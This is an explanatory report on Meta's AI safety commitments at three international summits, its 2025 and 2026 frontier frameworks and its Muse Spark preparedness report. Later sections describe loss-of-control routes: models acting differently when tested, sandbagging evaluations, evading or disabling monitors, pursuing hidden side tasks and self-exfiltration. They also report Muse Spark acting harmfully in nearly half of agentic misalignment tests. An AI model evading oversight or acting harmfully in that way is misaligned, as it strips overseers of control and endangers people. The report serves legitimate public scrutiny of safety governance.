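# Meta's commitments at the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris AI summits

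## What did Meta say at Bletchley Park and sign in Seoul?

Meta took part in three international AI summits between November 2023 and February 2025. Britain hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society discussed the safe development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Britain and the Republic of Korea hosted the second, the AI Seoul Summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024. There, 16 AI companies, including Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises. Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it will assess severe risks from its models and what it will do about them. The frameworks were due by the third summit, the AI Action Summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025.

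Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, spoke for the company at Bletchley. He had been Britain's deputy prime minister from 2010 to 2015 and joined Meta in 2018. Meta had an unusual stake in the talks because it was then the leading Western publisher of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. It had released one such language model, Llama 2, in July 2023. (Meta calls these releases open source, though Llama 2's licence prohibits certain uses.) A company that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, tighten the safeguards later or withdraw it. Meta can do none of this to a copy that someone has already downloaded, so the decision to release a model is the last safety decision it fully controls.

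### Clegg's remarks

Clegg made his best-known remarks before the summit opened. "I remember the 80s. There was this moral panic about video games," he told an event in London, and went on to mention radio, the bicycle and the internet. *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears* (Hogg, 2023) also reported his complaint of a "Dutch auction" in which critics tried to outdo one another with outlandish theories. Clegg said people had predicted ten years earlier that automation would leave no truck drivers, and now the United States was short of them. He blamed a "hype cycle" in which a technology's advocates are too zealous and its critics too pessimistic, according to *AI could be used to interfere with 2024 elections, Nick Clegg warns* (Forrest, 2023). He had already called worries about open models exaggerated when Meta released Llama 2 in July, according to The Independent's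 *Talk of AI dangers has 'run ahead of the technology'*.

On the morning of 1 November, as delegates gathered, Clegg told BBC Radio 4 that he wanted industry and government to cooperate "right now" on generative AI's role in the 2024 elections. He thought it made more sense to regulate the "use cases" of AI than to micromanage the technology "through the statute book". He called the summit a "worthwhile endeavour", provided that speculative predictions did not crowd out "proximate challenges".

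There is little record of what Clegg said inside the summit. A round-up of the first day by DailyAI (2023), a news site, reports that he called for consistent rules across the major jurisdictions and warned of the "danger" of over-speculating about AI's future. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended that day, gives a clearer account of Meta's stance in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. Martin divided the participants into those who feared human extinction, those who thought the downsides relatively benign, and a middle group that included himself. He wrote that Meta argued the optimists' case "in force" through Clegg and Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist.

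On the second day, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, chaired a round table that dealt partly with deepfakes and elections. Its published conclusion, that disinformation needed rapid, coordinated action by governments and industry, was close to Clegg's own. But the summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) name only the chairs, so none of it can be attributed to Clegg. The summit also debated open-source models, which participants thought might pose particular risks but might also promote innovation and transparency. The official account does not record who took which side.

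Dowden had answered Clegg on the first morning. LBC's *AI could be used to interfere with 2024 elections, Nick Clegg warns* (2023) reported that he agreed about elections, then added that one had to be "mindful" of the longer-term risks too. Others disagreed more sharply. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had argued in the run-up to the summit that people were deliberately building something cleverer than themselves and might not survive it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had already called open release "just not wise".

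Clegg's comparison is somewhat persuasive as a warning about prediction. Martin, who shared part of his worry, recalled that governments had once prepared in good faith for a "Cyber 9/11" while neglecting the ordinary software flaws that did the real damage. But we can't tell from past panics whether a given model would help someone build a weapon. That requires testing, which was the subject of the summit's second day.

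### The testing plan and the policy paper

Only governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, so Meta was not a signatory. The 28 governments, including those of the United States and China, acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. On 2 November, a smaller group of governments and companies, including Meta, agreed a plan for safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, lists Meta among ten AI developers, alongside the European Union and ten countries, which did not include China.

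The wording is soft. The participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models against national security, safety and societal risks. They acknowledged that developers are responsible for devising and conducting safety tests, and that governments have a growing role in seeing that outside evaluations take place before and after deployment. They expressed a "shared ambition" to put this into practice. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) goes a little further, reporting that the companies agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of the next iteration of their models, and that Britain welcomed commitments from those present to let its new AI Safety Institute test frontier models before deployment.

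Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called this a "landmark agreement". Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) more usefully described it as non-binding. Meta had promised to support outside testing, but the published texts don't specify which models would be tested, when, or the minimum access testers would get, and they set no consequence for refusing.

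Meta had also submitted a written safety policy. Donelan had asked the leading developers for theirs in September, and the government published the replies on 27 October. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas it wanted the policies to cover, including model evaluations, the security of model weights and monitoring for misuse. The first area, "responsible capability scaling", was the most demanding. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* explains that a company would state in advance which risks it will monitor, whom it will notify if it finds them, and at what level of dangerous capability it would slow down or pause.

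AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds a copy of Meta's reply, *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Meta)* (2023). In the section on capability scaling, Meta described its decade of research, its five pillars of responsible AI and the voluntary White House Commitments it had joined that July, but named no level at which it would pause. It gave more detail on testing. Employees, contractors and outside vendors had attacked Llama 2 to find its weaknesses, and more than 2,500 hackers had tried models from Meta and other companies at the DEFCON convention in Las Vegas. Meta had also tested whether its models could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. It called the findings "marginal" and said it had mitigated them, but gave no figures.

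Meta's entire answer on monitoring for misuse after deployment was "See response above." In that earlier response, Meta described channels through which users can report bugs, risky outputs and licence breaches. It then argued for open release on the grounds that thousands of contributors find and fix flaws faster than one company could. Meta acknowledged that "Not every model or technology is appropriate for open source licences", but did not say how it would identify those that are not.

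In *AI Safety Policies*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, 15 outside researchers compared six companies' replies with 42 practices that the government had recommended. They gave two points where a policy met the practice, one where it might and none where it did not. Meta came last with 48 per cent, or about 40 points out of 84. Amazon scored 58 per cent, OpenAI 74, Microsoft and Google DeepMind 75 each, and Anthropic 82. Meta did well on research into risks and lost most of its points on securing weights and preventing misuse.

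Some of that gap exists because a company that releases its model weights cannot follow several of the recommended practices, such as rapidly withdrawing a model. Whether this is unfair depends on whether one thinks open models should be exempt from those practices or ruled out by them. Of the six companies, only Anthropic had published a scaling policy. The reviewers called their work a rapid review and invited criticism.

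Soares (2023), in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, also ranked Meta's policy last, calling it "far worse than Amazon's". This is unsurprising, since Soares favours an indefinite pause on progress towards smarter-than-human AI and regards open weights as already harmful. His colleague Matthew Gray, who read the papers more closely, also put Meta last and described it as "fighting the brief at several points". Gray cautioned that a meaningful judgement would require looking at what the companies had done and said elsewhere, because the papers alone gave a reader little to evaluate. That caution applies to both rankings.

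Evidence of whether developers kept the testing promise began to appear in spring 2024, but little of it concerns Meta directly. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report from late April that three of four major developers that had agreed to pre-release testing at Bletchley had yet to give the British institute pre-release access to their models. Computer Weekly does not name the four. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, wrote of "real engagement from the leading companies" on such testing, also without naming any. More recently, CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reported new agreements under which OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have shared frontier models before deployment. Meta is not on that list. This does not prove that it refused, but none of these accounts shows Meta sharing a model before release.

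### The Seoul commitments

Six months after Bletchley, the companies signed more specific commitments in Seoul. Nine of the first 16 signatories were American: Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China.

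In his statement for Meta in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Clegg mentioned the release of Llama 3 and of new open-source safety tools, praised "democratizing access to this technology" and hoped for a "streamlining of international initiatives". He did not mention risk thresholds or the possibility of withholding a model. Several other executives were just as general, so this may not mean much, but the statement is consistent with what he had said at Bletchley.

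AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which has eight numbered paragraphs. In paragraph I, the companies commit to assessing the risks of their frontier models across the whole life cycle, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider what a model can do, where people will use it, how well the safeguards work and, again "as appropriate", the results of outside evaluations.

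Paragraph II is about risk thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately mitigates it. Each company sets its own thresholds with input from "trusted actors", which may include its home government (for Meta, the United States). It must explain how it chose them and give specific examples of when a model would pose intolerable risk. It must also check whether a model has crossed a threshold and monitor how close the model is to doing so. A threshold may rest on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, but it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

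Under paragraph III, the companies explain how they will choose and apply mitigations, such as changing a model's behaviour or securing unreleased weights. Under paragraph IV, they must have an explicit process for handling a risk that reaches a threshold. A company may continue developing and deploying the model only if it judges that the residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no mitigation can achieve that, the signatories promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

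This is the strongest sentence in the text, and it affects Meta differently because Meta publishes open weights. A company that serves a model from its own computers can withdraw it if a problem appears after deployment. When Meta publishes a model's weights, it has to estimate the residual risk correctly before release, including the risk that users will remove the safeguards.

In paragraph V the companies promise to keep investing in their ability to carry out the first four commitments, and in VI to adhere to their commitments, with internal governance, assigned roles and sufficient resources. In VII they promise to tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the good it would do society. Whatever they keep from the public for these reasons, they should disclose to trusted actors such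 as their home governments. In VIII they promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it, so a company could meet this commitment by stating that no outsiders take part.

A separate list commits the signatories to "current best practices":

- internal and external red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a model to find its faults) for severe and novel threats
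- work toward information sharing
- cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased weights
- incentives for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities
- ways for users to tell when audio or images come from an AI
- public reports on what models can do, where they fall short and what they are suited to
- research on societal risks
- the use of frontier AI on "the world's greatest challenges"

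Much of the Seoul text was not new to Meta. Its paper for Bletchley quotes the White House Commitments on information sharing and on safeguards for model weights, and the Seoul wording is nearly the same. Seoul added the risk thresholds, the promise to stop if risks could not be kept below them, and the duty to publish a framework.

Some of these promises a reader can check at a desk, and others show only in what Meta does.

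| Paragraph | What a published document can show | What only conduct can show |
|---|---|---|
| I. Risk assessment | That Meta has described a method | That it ran the assessment before each release |
| II. Thresholds | That thresholds exist, with reasons and examples | That Meta tested its models against them |
| III. Mitigations | How Meta intends to choose and apply them | That they work |
| IV. Promise to stop | That there is a process for a breach | That Meta holds back a model over the line |
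| V. Investment | Very little | Money and staff over several years |
| VI. Accountability | Who holds which role | That those people have the resources and are heeded |
| VII. Transparency | That reports on implementation appear | That the omissions fall within the exception |
| VIII. Outsiders | That Meta has explained their part | That they really had it |

Paragraph IV is the hardest to verify. If Meta never withholds a model, it may be because no model has crossed a threshold, the company set the threshold too high, or it misjudged the risk. Outsiders can't tell which unless Meta also publishes its test results.

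The commitments are also voluntary, and no body is responsible for enforcing them. They cover only frontier models, which the signatories define as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a company could argue that they don't apply to a model some way behind the leaders. The signatories may also change their approach later if they say so publicly and give reasons. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who led the summits' scientific report, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that regulation would "obviously have to" accompany it. A spokesperson for the British technology department said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary promises were enough, given the trouble over access to models since Bletchley.

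Publishing a framework was the only promise with a deadline. Meta published its own on 3 February 2025, a week before the deadline according to *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Four more companies joined the original 16 signatories after Seoul, but not all of them published a framework. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had, including Meta, in the December 2025 version of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

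## What did the framework that Meta published before Paris commit it to?

In its Frontier AI Framework, Meta promised to stop developing any model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic threat, and to withhold any model that would significantly help bring one about. Meta alone would judge whether a model met either condition, and a competitor's release could change that judgment.

Meta's accompanying announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), linked the framework to the company's Seoul promise but spent much of its space defending open release. Meta argued that free access to powerful models helps competition and innovation and is "essential for cementing America's position as a leader". It also argued that openness improves risk assessment, because outsiders test the models and the company learns from what they find. That works for ordinary flaws, but outsiders would find a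 catastrophic capability only after the model's release.

### Meta and the Paris summit

Clegg was leaving by then. Semafor's *Meta will appoint Republican Joel Kaplan to lead global policy team* (2025) had reported on 2 January that his deputy, Joel Kaplan, a former White House deputy chief of staff under George W. Bush, would replace him. The day after the framework came out, Kaplan said at a Meta event in Brussels that the company would not sign the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI as it stood, according to Kroet's *Meta top official warns penalising US companies will not make EU competitive* (2025). Independent experts were drafting the code to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, including its rules on assessing and mitigating risk. Kaplan called the draft's additional requirements "unworkable". Meta's rejection of the draft was consistent with publishing its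 own safety rules, since the Seoul commitments left each company to set its own thresholds.

Dawn's *Scientists’ conference kicks off global AI summit in Paris* (2025) reported that Yann LeCun attended the scientists' conference that began the summit week. The weekend after the summit, Kaplan argued for open-source AI on a panel in Munich, according to Meta's *Joel Kaplan at the Munich Security Conference* (2025).

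The Paris summit did not examine the frameworks. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet wrote in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that its programme left out any follow-up with the companies that had promised them. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* said that Paris was supposed to build on the Seoul promises and "ignored them entirely". Both pieces are hostile to the summit, but the official statement, which the United States and Britain refused to sign, supports their account. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the signatories praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there", but don't ask whether anyone had kept them.

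### From catastrophic outcome to release decision

Meta (2025) sets its thresholds by starting from the harm it wants to prevent and working backwards, whereas many companies base theirs on what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Meta belongs, describes this in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) as an emerging approach meant to accommodate AI's dual uses. Graduate-level biology, for example, is useful to both vaccine researchers and weapon makers, so a threshold based on that knowledge alone would cover both uses.

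Meta first chooses the outcomes. Each must satisfy four criteria:

- **Plausible:** Meta can identify a causal pathway to the outcome and define at least one threat scenario along it that it can simulate.
- **Catastrophic:** the harm would be large, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new:** nobody can currently bring about the outcome as described, at that scale, with that kind of attacker or for that cost, using existing tools.
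- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the effects immediately, or no feasible measure could prevent them.

The framework lists six outcomes. The three in cybersecurity are the automated compromise of a well-defended corporate network, the automated discovery and exploitation of critical software flaws before defenders can patch them, and widespread economic damage from long-running scams. The other three concern chemical and biological weapons: the spread of known medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skills, the spread of high-impact biological weapons to highly skilled groups, and the development of biological weapons with new capabilities.

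For each outcome, Meta describes one or more threat scenarios in which a model could help bring it about. In one, a small group without much skill uses a model to carry out complex laboratory procedures reliably. Meta gives examples of the "enabling capabilities" the model would need, such as reproducing a complete laboratory protocol and interpreting scientific data. It withholds the full lists and the detailed steps, saying it wants to better understand how to balance transparency with security.

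Before building a model, Meta compares it with a "reference class" of similar models. If it expects the new model to go well beyond them, it looks for novel risks in advance. It then tests an early version for the enabling capabilities. If they are too weak, training continues and Meta keeps monitoring them. If they are strong enough, Meta tests whether the model could carry out the scenario, allowing for the extra tools an attacker might add. It may also run an uplift study, which compares people using the model with a control group without it. Meta typically repeats its tests near the end of training.

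The results put the model in one of three categories:

| Threshold | Condition | Response | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment | Stop development | A small number of experts |
| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable one | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | A core research team |
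| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift | Release | Depends on the release strategy |

Finally, reviewers assess the residual risk, and a leadership team approves the release, asks for more tests or requires further mitigations.

### A worked example

One of the cybersecurity scenarios is an automated version of "pig butchering", a fraud in which the scammer befriends a victim over weeks before taking their money. To fit the scenario, a model must handle the whole operation: grooming victims, avoiding detection, coordinating across platforms and moving the funds. This must also cost significantly less than criminals would pay on the black market.

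Suppose Meta trains a model that grooms scam victims convincingly in 20 languages but needs people to set up the accounts and move the money. A gang using it could handle perhaps four times as many victims with the same staff. That looks like significant uplift, which would make the model high-risk and bar Meta from releasing it until mitigations bring the risk down to moderate. But Meta sets no figure for "significant", so its senior decision-makers would have to decide whether a fourfold gain qualifies.

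If a later model could run the entire fraud unaided, and no other available tool could, Meta would have to mitigate the risk in the form of the model it plans to deploy. If it couldn't, the framework would class the model as critical and Meta would stop developing it.

The model's rating would change if a competitor had already released one that does the same for the same price. Meta defines a model as critical if "a specified threat scenario would not occur without this particular model". The fraud would now occur anyway, so Meta's model would no longer be critical. Strictly, it wouldn't be high-risk either, because that category covers only models that do not enable a scenario. It could even be moderate, because the control group in Meta's uplift studies may use "existing AI models", and scammers who already have the competitor's model would gain little from Meta's. Meta could therefore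 release the same model it would otherwise have stopped developing. It could also drop the scam outcome from its list, since the outcome would no longer be net new.

Meta may not apply the words this literally. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), concludes that Meta appears to measure risk relative to other firms' models, but that it is unclear how. Meta does not say, for instance, whether a competitor's model counts if its safeguards block most scammers.

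The relative test has a reasonable basis, since withholding a model prevents nothing if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. But Williams and colleagues point out that this holds only if criminals know about the other model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing by combining the two. They add that increases too small to matter individually can accumulate as each company measures itself against the last release. Open weights weaken the argument further, because a downloadable model may pose quite different risks from an equally capable hosted one.

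### The framework beside the Seoul text

The eight Seoul paragraphs, in AGORA's copy, provide a test of what Meta wrote.

| Seoul paragraph | On paper | Why |
|---|---|---|
| I. Risk assessment | Met | Meta describes assessments before, during and after training |
| II. Thresholds | Partly met | It gives thresholds, reasons and examples, but no measure an outsider could apply |
| III. Mitigations | Partly met | It names four example techniques but says little about choosing between them |
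| IV. Promise to stop | Met, with qualifications | It promises a halt and sets out a process, but may revise the scenarios after a breach |
| V. Investment | Partly met | It names three areas for research, without budgets or staffing |
| VI. Accountability | Mostly missing | It refers to a "leadership team" but assigns no specific roles or resources |
| VII. Transparency | Partly met | It plans to share model cards and papers, but does not promise to publish threshold results |
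| VIII. Outsiders | Partly met | Experts help "where appropriate", but Meta does not explain who, if anyone, checks its adherence |

The framework is weak under paragraph III partly because Meta releases its models openly. The framework's four examples of safeguards are fine-tuning, filtering for misuse, sanctions screening with location blocks, and staged release. Someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out the filters and location blocks and undo the fine-tuning.

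The lack of numbers matters most under paragraph II, since the Seoul text calls for thresholds whose breach can be assessed. Meta says in a footnote that the science of evaluation is not yet robust enough for definitive measures of uplift, so experts weigh the evidence and senior decision-makers approve the result. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series, faults all five frameworks it reviews for having no process to estimate probabilities, and argues that even a rough guess is more informative than no estimate. Meta's point is a fair reason not to fix one permanent number for every model, but it doesn't explain why the company couldn't publish a provisional estimate for each model, or at least the experts' reasoning.

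For any model below the critical threshold, Meta will also consider "both potential risks and benefits" in deciding how to develop and release it. Read alone, this might allow Meta to release a high-risk model that was useful enough, but its more specific rule against releasing such models externally should probably prevail. Expected benefits could still influence a close decision about whether uplift is significant. The Seoul text does not provide for weighing benefits against risks when a model's risk exceeds a threshold.

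The framework defines the models it covers in two different ways. The scope section follows the Seoul wording and includes models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, while the appendix defines frontier AI as models that "exceed" those capabilities. This may be a drafting slip, but under the appendix definition a model that only equalled the best available would fall outside the framework, however dangerous it was. The competitor's scam model in the example could therefore help take Meta's own model out of scope.

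The framework's list of outcomes omits loss of control, in which an AI system escapes or undermines human oversight. It also omits nuclear weapons, although Meta had told the British government before Bletchley that it tested for them. Meta says it assesses more risks than the framework covers. The framework mentions deception as something that could distort test results, and automated AI research as something that could strengthen a model, but sets no threshold for either. The Seoul commitments don't list the risks a framework must cover, so these gaps are not breaches, but they are serious for a document about catastrophe. Google DeepMind's framework, revised a day after Meta's appeared, included an exploratory section on models that deceive their developers about their goals. Meta didn't make loss of control a risk area until the framework's 2026 successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

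The "plausible" criterion helps explain the omission. Meta wants scenarios it can simulate, so that it can decide what to build based on evidence rather than speculation. Collman and colleagues object that failing to find a pathway to disaster does not mean there is none. They are right that the criterion leaves the framework with no allowance for surprises. Meta does promise periodic workshops with experts to look for new outcomes, but these would help only if the experts thought of a danger before a model posed it.

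### How well the criticisms hold up

In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, which wanted binding safety rules in the United States, welcomed Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release. It criticised the focus on misuse and asked what "uniquely" meant, and whether a model would still count if another model or a few human experts could do the same.

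The appendix largely answers the first question, and in the scam example the answer is the worrying one. The framework is better on human experts than the critics feared. Several scenarios specify a cost or an attacker's skill level, so the existence of human scammers does not excuse a model that does their work for far less money.

The Center for AI Policy also objected that a model must have all the enabling capabilities before it crosses a threshold, so one that helped with a single important step would not count. This is true of the first screening for the critical threshold. But the high threshold covers models that significantly improve performance on "key capabilities or tasks", and one important step could be enough. A model that lacks some of the enabling capabilities could still pose a high risk that goes undetected, because Meta says only that its closer evaluations "may include"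 the uplift study that would reveal it.

The framework commits Meta to protecting a critical model against theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought this amounted to a promise to act when it suited the company, and doubted that a policy with such a disclaimer fulfilled a commitment. The technical condition is reasonable, since no security is perfect, but the commercial one is hard to defend because the Seoul text calls for "robust security controls" on unreleased weights and makes no exception for cost. Oddly, Meta attaches the qualification to critical models but not to high-risk ones, so its wording is weakest for the models most worth stealing. The qualification does not apply to Meta's promise to stop development.

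That promise has a different loophole. Zach Stein-Perlman argued in *Meta Frontier AI Framework* that Meta could avoid ever having to stop by narrowing the "proposed deployment context" or planning very aggressive safeguards. For instance, if the scam model were too dangerous to offer as a download, Meta could propose a closely monitored service instead. This would often be the right decision because it would reduce the risk, but having this option makes the promise to stop much narrower than it first appears. In most cases, Meta is promising only not to release the weights.

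Meta can also reclassify a critical model. When a model appears to cross the critical threshold, the company pauses development and looks for other barriers to the catastrophe. If it finds some, it adds threat scenarios for defeating them to the framework and tests again, after which "the model can move to the High threshold". In the scam example, Meta might decide that banks' checks on large transfers still prevented widespread damage, add a scenario for defeating those checks and resume development.

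Meta argues that anchoring thresholds to outcomes avoids "over-ascribing risk" to a capability that may never cause harm. If a barrier does block the catastrophe, a permanent halt would be excessive, and the new classification does not permit release. But the Seoul commitments called for thresholds defined in advance, and this clause would let Meta redraw its scenarios after a model had met one, without outside agreement. Barriers can also disappear. If Meta later mitigated the remaining risk and released the weights, they would still be in circulation when someone found a way past the banks.

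## What has Meta done under the framework since 2025?

Meta released Llama 4, its first major family of models under the 2025 framework, in April 2025, two months after publishing the framework. The Llama 4 model card described tests of whether the models could help people carry out chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and concluded that the models did not plausibly enable catastrophic cyber outcomes. That conclusion is close to the framework's language but is not a rating on the framework's scale. The framework did not require Meta to publish a rating or to say whether it regarded a model as frontier AI, so readers can't tell from the release whether Meta followed its own procedure.

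Meta published a rating for an open-weight research model for coding. Applying the framework's relative test, it judged the model's risk to be moderate, reasoning that release was unlikely to raise cyber, chemical or biological risks much compared with what was already available.

On 8 April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model in a new family from Meta Superintelligence Labs. It did not release the weights, a change from how it had released earlier models. On the same day, it published the 2026 framework, which changed its rules.

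### What the 2026 framework changed

| | 2025 framework | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Critical: condition | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
| Critical: response | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
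| High: condition | The model gives significant uplift towards a scenario | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario |
| High: response | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate: response | Release | Deploy |
| Risk areas | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| Who decides | A "leadership team" | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk |
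| Published results | No promise to publish threshold results | A preparedness report for each frontier release |

By Meta's definitions, a model "substantially contributes" to an outcome if it is a material factor in it, and "uniquely enables" the outcome if it is an essential controlling factor. Meta's change log isn't quite right in describing the first phrase as replacing the second for both the high and critical thresholds. The 2025 high threshold was already based on significant uplift, so its scope may have changed little, and "uniquely enable" still appears in the test for deploying a critical model.

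The clearest expansion of the critical category is that it now also includes a model that could be a material factor while Meta is still building it, for instance because someone steals the weights or the model acts autonomously inside the company.

The revision also makes it harder for a competitor's release to change a rating. An outcome now counts as net new if nobody could bring it about with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". The cybersecurity scenarios likewise compare costs with those in a world without frontier AI. A competitor's scam model would no longer remove the scam outcome from Meta's list. But the control group in an uplift study may still use existing AI models, so a competitor's release could still affect a rating.

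Some of Meta's thresholds are now numerical. In cybersecurity, Meta gives a model capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver must exploit a flaw to find a hidden piece of text. If the model scores below 75 per cent in every category of simple challenge, with ten attempts at each, Meta rates it moderate or lower. Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates it high and withholds it until harder tests are complete. Meta confirms the high rating if, for example, the model breaks into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without triggering an alert.

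For chemical and biological risks, Meta gives an example based on BioTIER, a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests. In this example, a high-risk model with safeguards must refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time, and at least 40 per cent of the time when users try typical tricks to get around the safeguards. The second figure is lenient, since it would allow up to three in five of those attempts to succeed. Meta may revise these numbers, but outsiders can check published results against them, which they could not do with the term "significant uplift".

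For loss of control, which Meta defines as something people cannot feasibly reverse, the company looks for two routes:

- **Failed evaluation:** AI research accelerates beyond the company's ability to test new models, or a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.
- **Failed monitoring:** a model disables the systems that watch it, or learns to avoid them.

The first screening tests check whether a model can consistently complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, whether it can selectively change its performance when evaluated, and whether it can pursue a competing side task without doing noticeably worse on the main one. Meta has not yet set thresholds for escape, such as a model copying its own weights to another computer. It has also left out nuclear weapons for now, arguing that attackers lack materials more than expertise.

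The new definition of frontier AI resolves the earlier conflict between "match" and "exceed". It covers any model likely to be more capable in a risk area than Meta's own existing models, even if rivals' models are more capable, and any model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Computing power alone would be a poor guide to capability, since Meta claims it could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing (Fortune, 2026).

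Meta has named the responsible officers, which provides much of what was missing under paragraph VI of the Seoul commitments. The Chief AI Officer must also ensure that the Director has enough staff, money and computing power. Both officers work for Meta, though, and no outsider has a veto. Meta promises to review the framework at least once a year and to publish its reasons for any change.

### Does Meta still promise to stop?

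In the 2025 text, Meta wrote that if it could not mitigate a critical model, it would "stop development and implement the measures" in its table. The 2026 version removes the words "stop development" and keeps only the promise to implement the measures. The table allows development to proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", a phrase it does not define. Meta also wrote in its change log that all thresholds "now permit proceeding" with sufficient mitigations. On this reading, Meta has replaced a promise to halt with a promise to manage the risk. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, has accused Meta of weakening its pledges.

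Under the 2026 framework, Meta will continue developing a critical model only after completing its risk assessments and validating safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate or lower. This also commits Meta to stop if those conditions aren't met. The 2025 framework similarly allowed release only once Meta had reduced the risk to moderate, and paragraph IV of the Seoul text has the same conditional structure.

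The second reading is right about release, because the rule is essentially unchanged there. Meta now applies the rule to more models during development, but states the consequence less plainly. If the scam model could run an entire fraud and no safeguard worked, the reader would now have to infer from the conditions for continuing that Meta must stop. The same two officers would decide whether the safeguards were good enough. The framework now only implies the Seoul promise "not to develop or deploy", which makes it harder to hold Meta to that promise.

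### The Muse Spark report

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April 2026, 20 days after the model's launch. Meta's launch-day post, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), already described the report's findings, so the April date may be that of a revision. The framework requires publication only "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which sets no deadline.

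Meta tested Muse Spark in three configurations: the model alone, a version not trained to refuse requests, and the finished Meta AI assistant with its safeguards. It rated the model's chemical and biological risk as high before safeguards. The model performed well above human experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, and scored 92 per cent on a test of the practical obstacles to carrying out an attack. Meta could not rule out that releasing the model without safeguards would contribute substantially to a threat scenario.

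Meta responded with refusals, systems to deter persistent misuse and monitoring of users' behaviour over time. With these in place, Meta AI refused 98 per cent of BioTIER requests, compared with 95 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 75 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 59 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta then rated the remaining risk moderate or lower. The refusal rate is good evidence that the assistant refuses direct requests, but Meta withheld details of the other safeguards to avoid weakening them.

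Cybersecurity was an easier case, and Meta rated Muse Spark's risk as moderate or lower. The model solved 65 per cent of the challenges in Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, on the first attempt, compared with 93 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Muse Spark also completed none of ten more complex attack scenarios.

Meta gave loss of control the same rating, but one result came close to its limit. In the Agentic Misalignment test, which measures harmful actions by a model working autonomously, Muse Spark acted harmfully 47.7 per cent of the time. Meta's example of an acceptable maximum was 50 per cent, which is a generous limit. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Meta published the limit on the day it launched the model, so outsiders can't tell whether it chose the number before seeing the result. Other evidence supports the rating, including the model's difficulty in pursuing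 a hidden objective alongside its main task.

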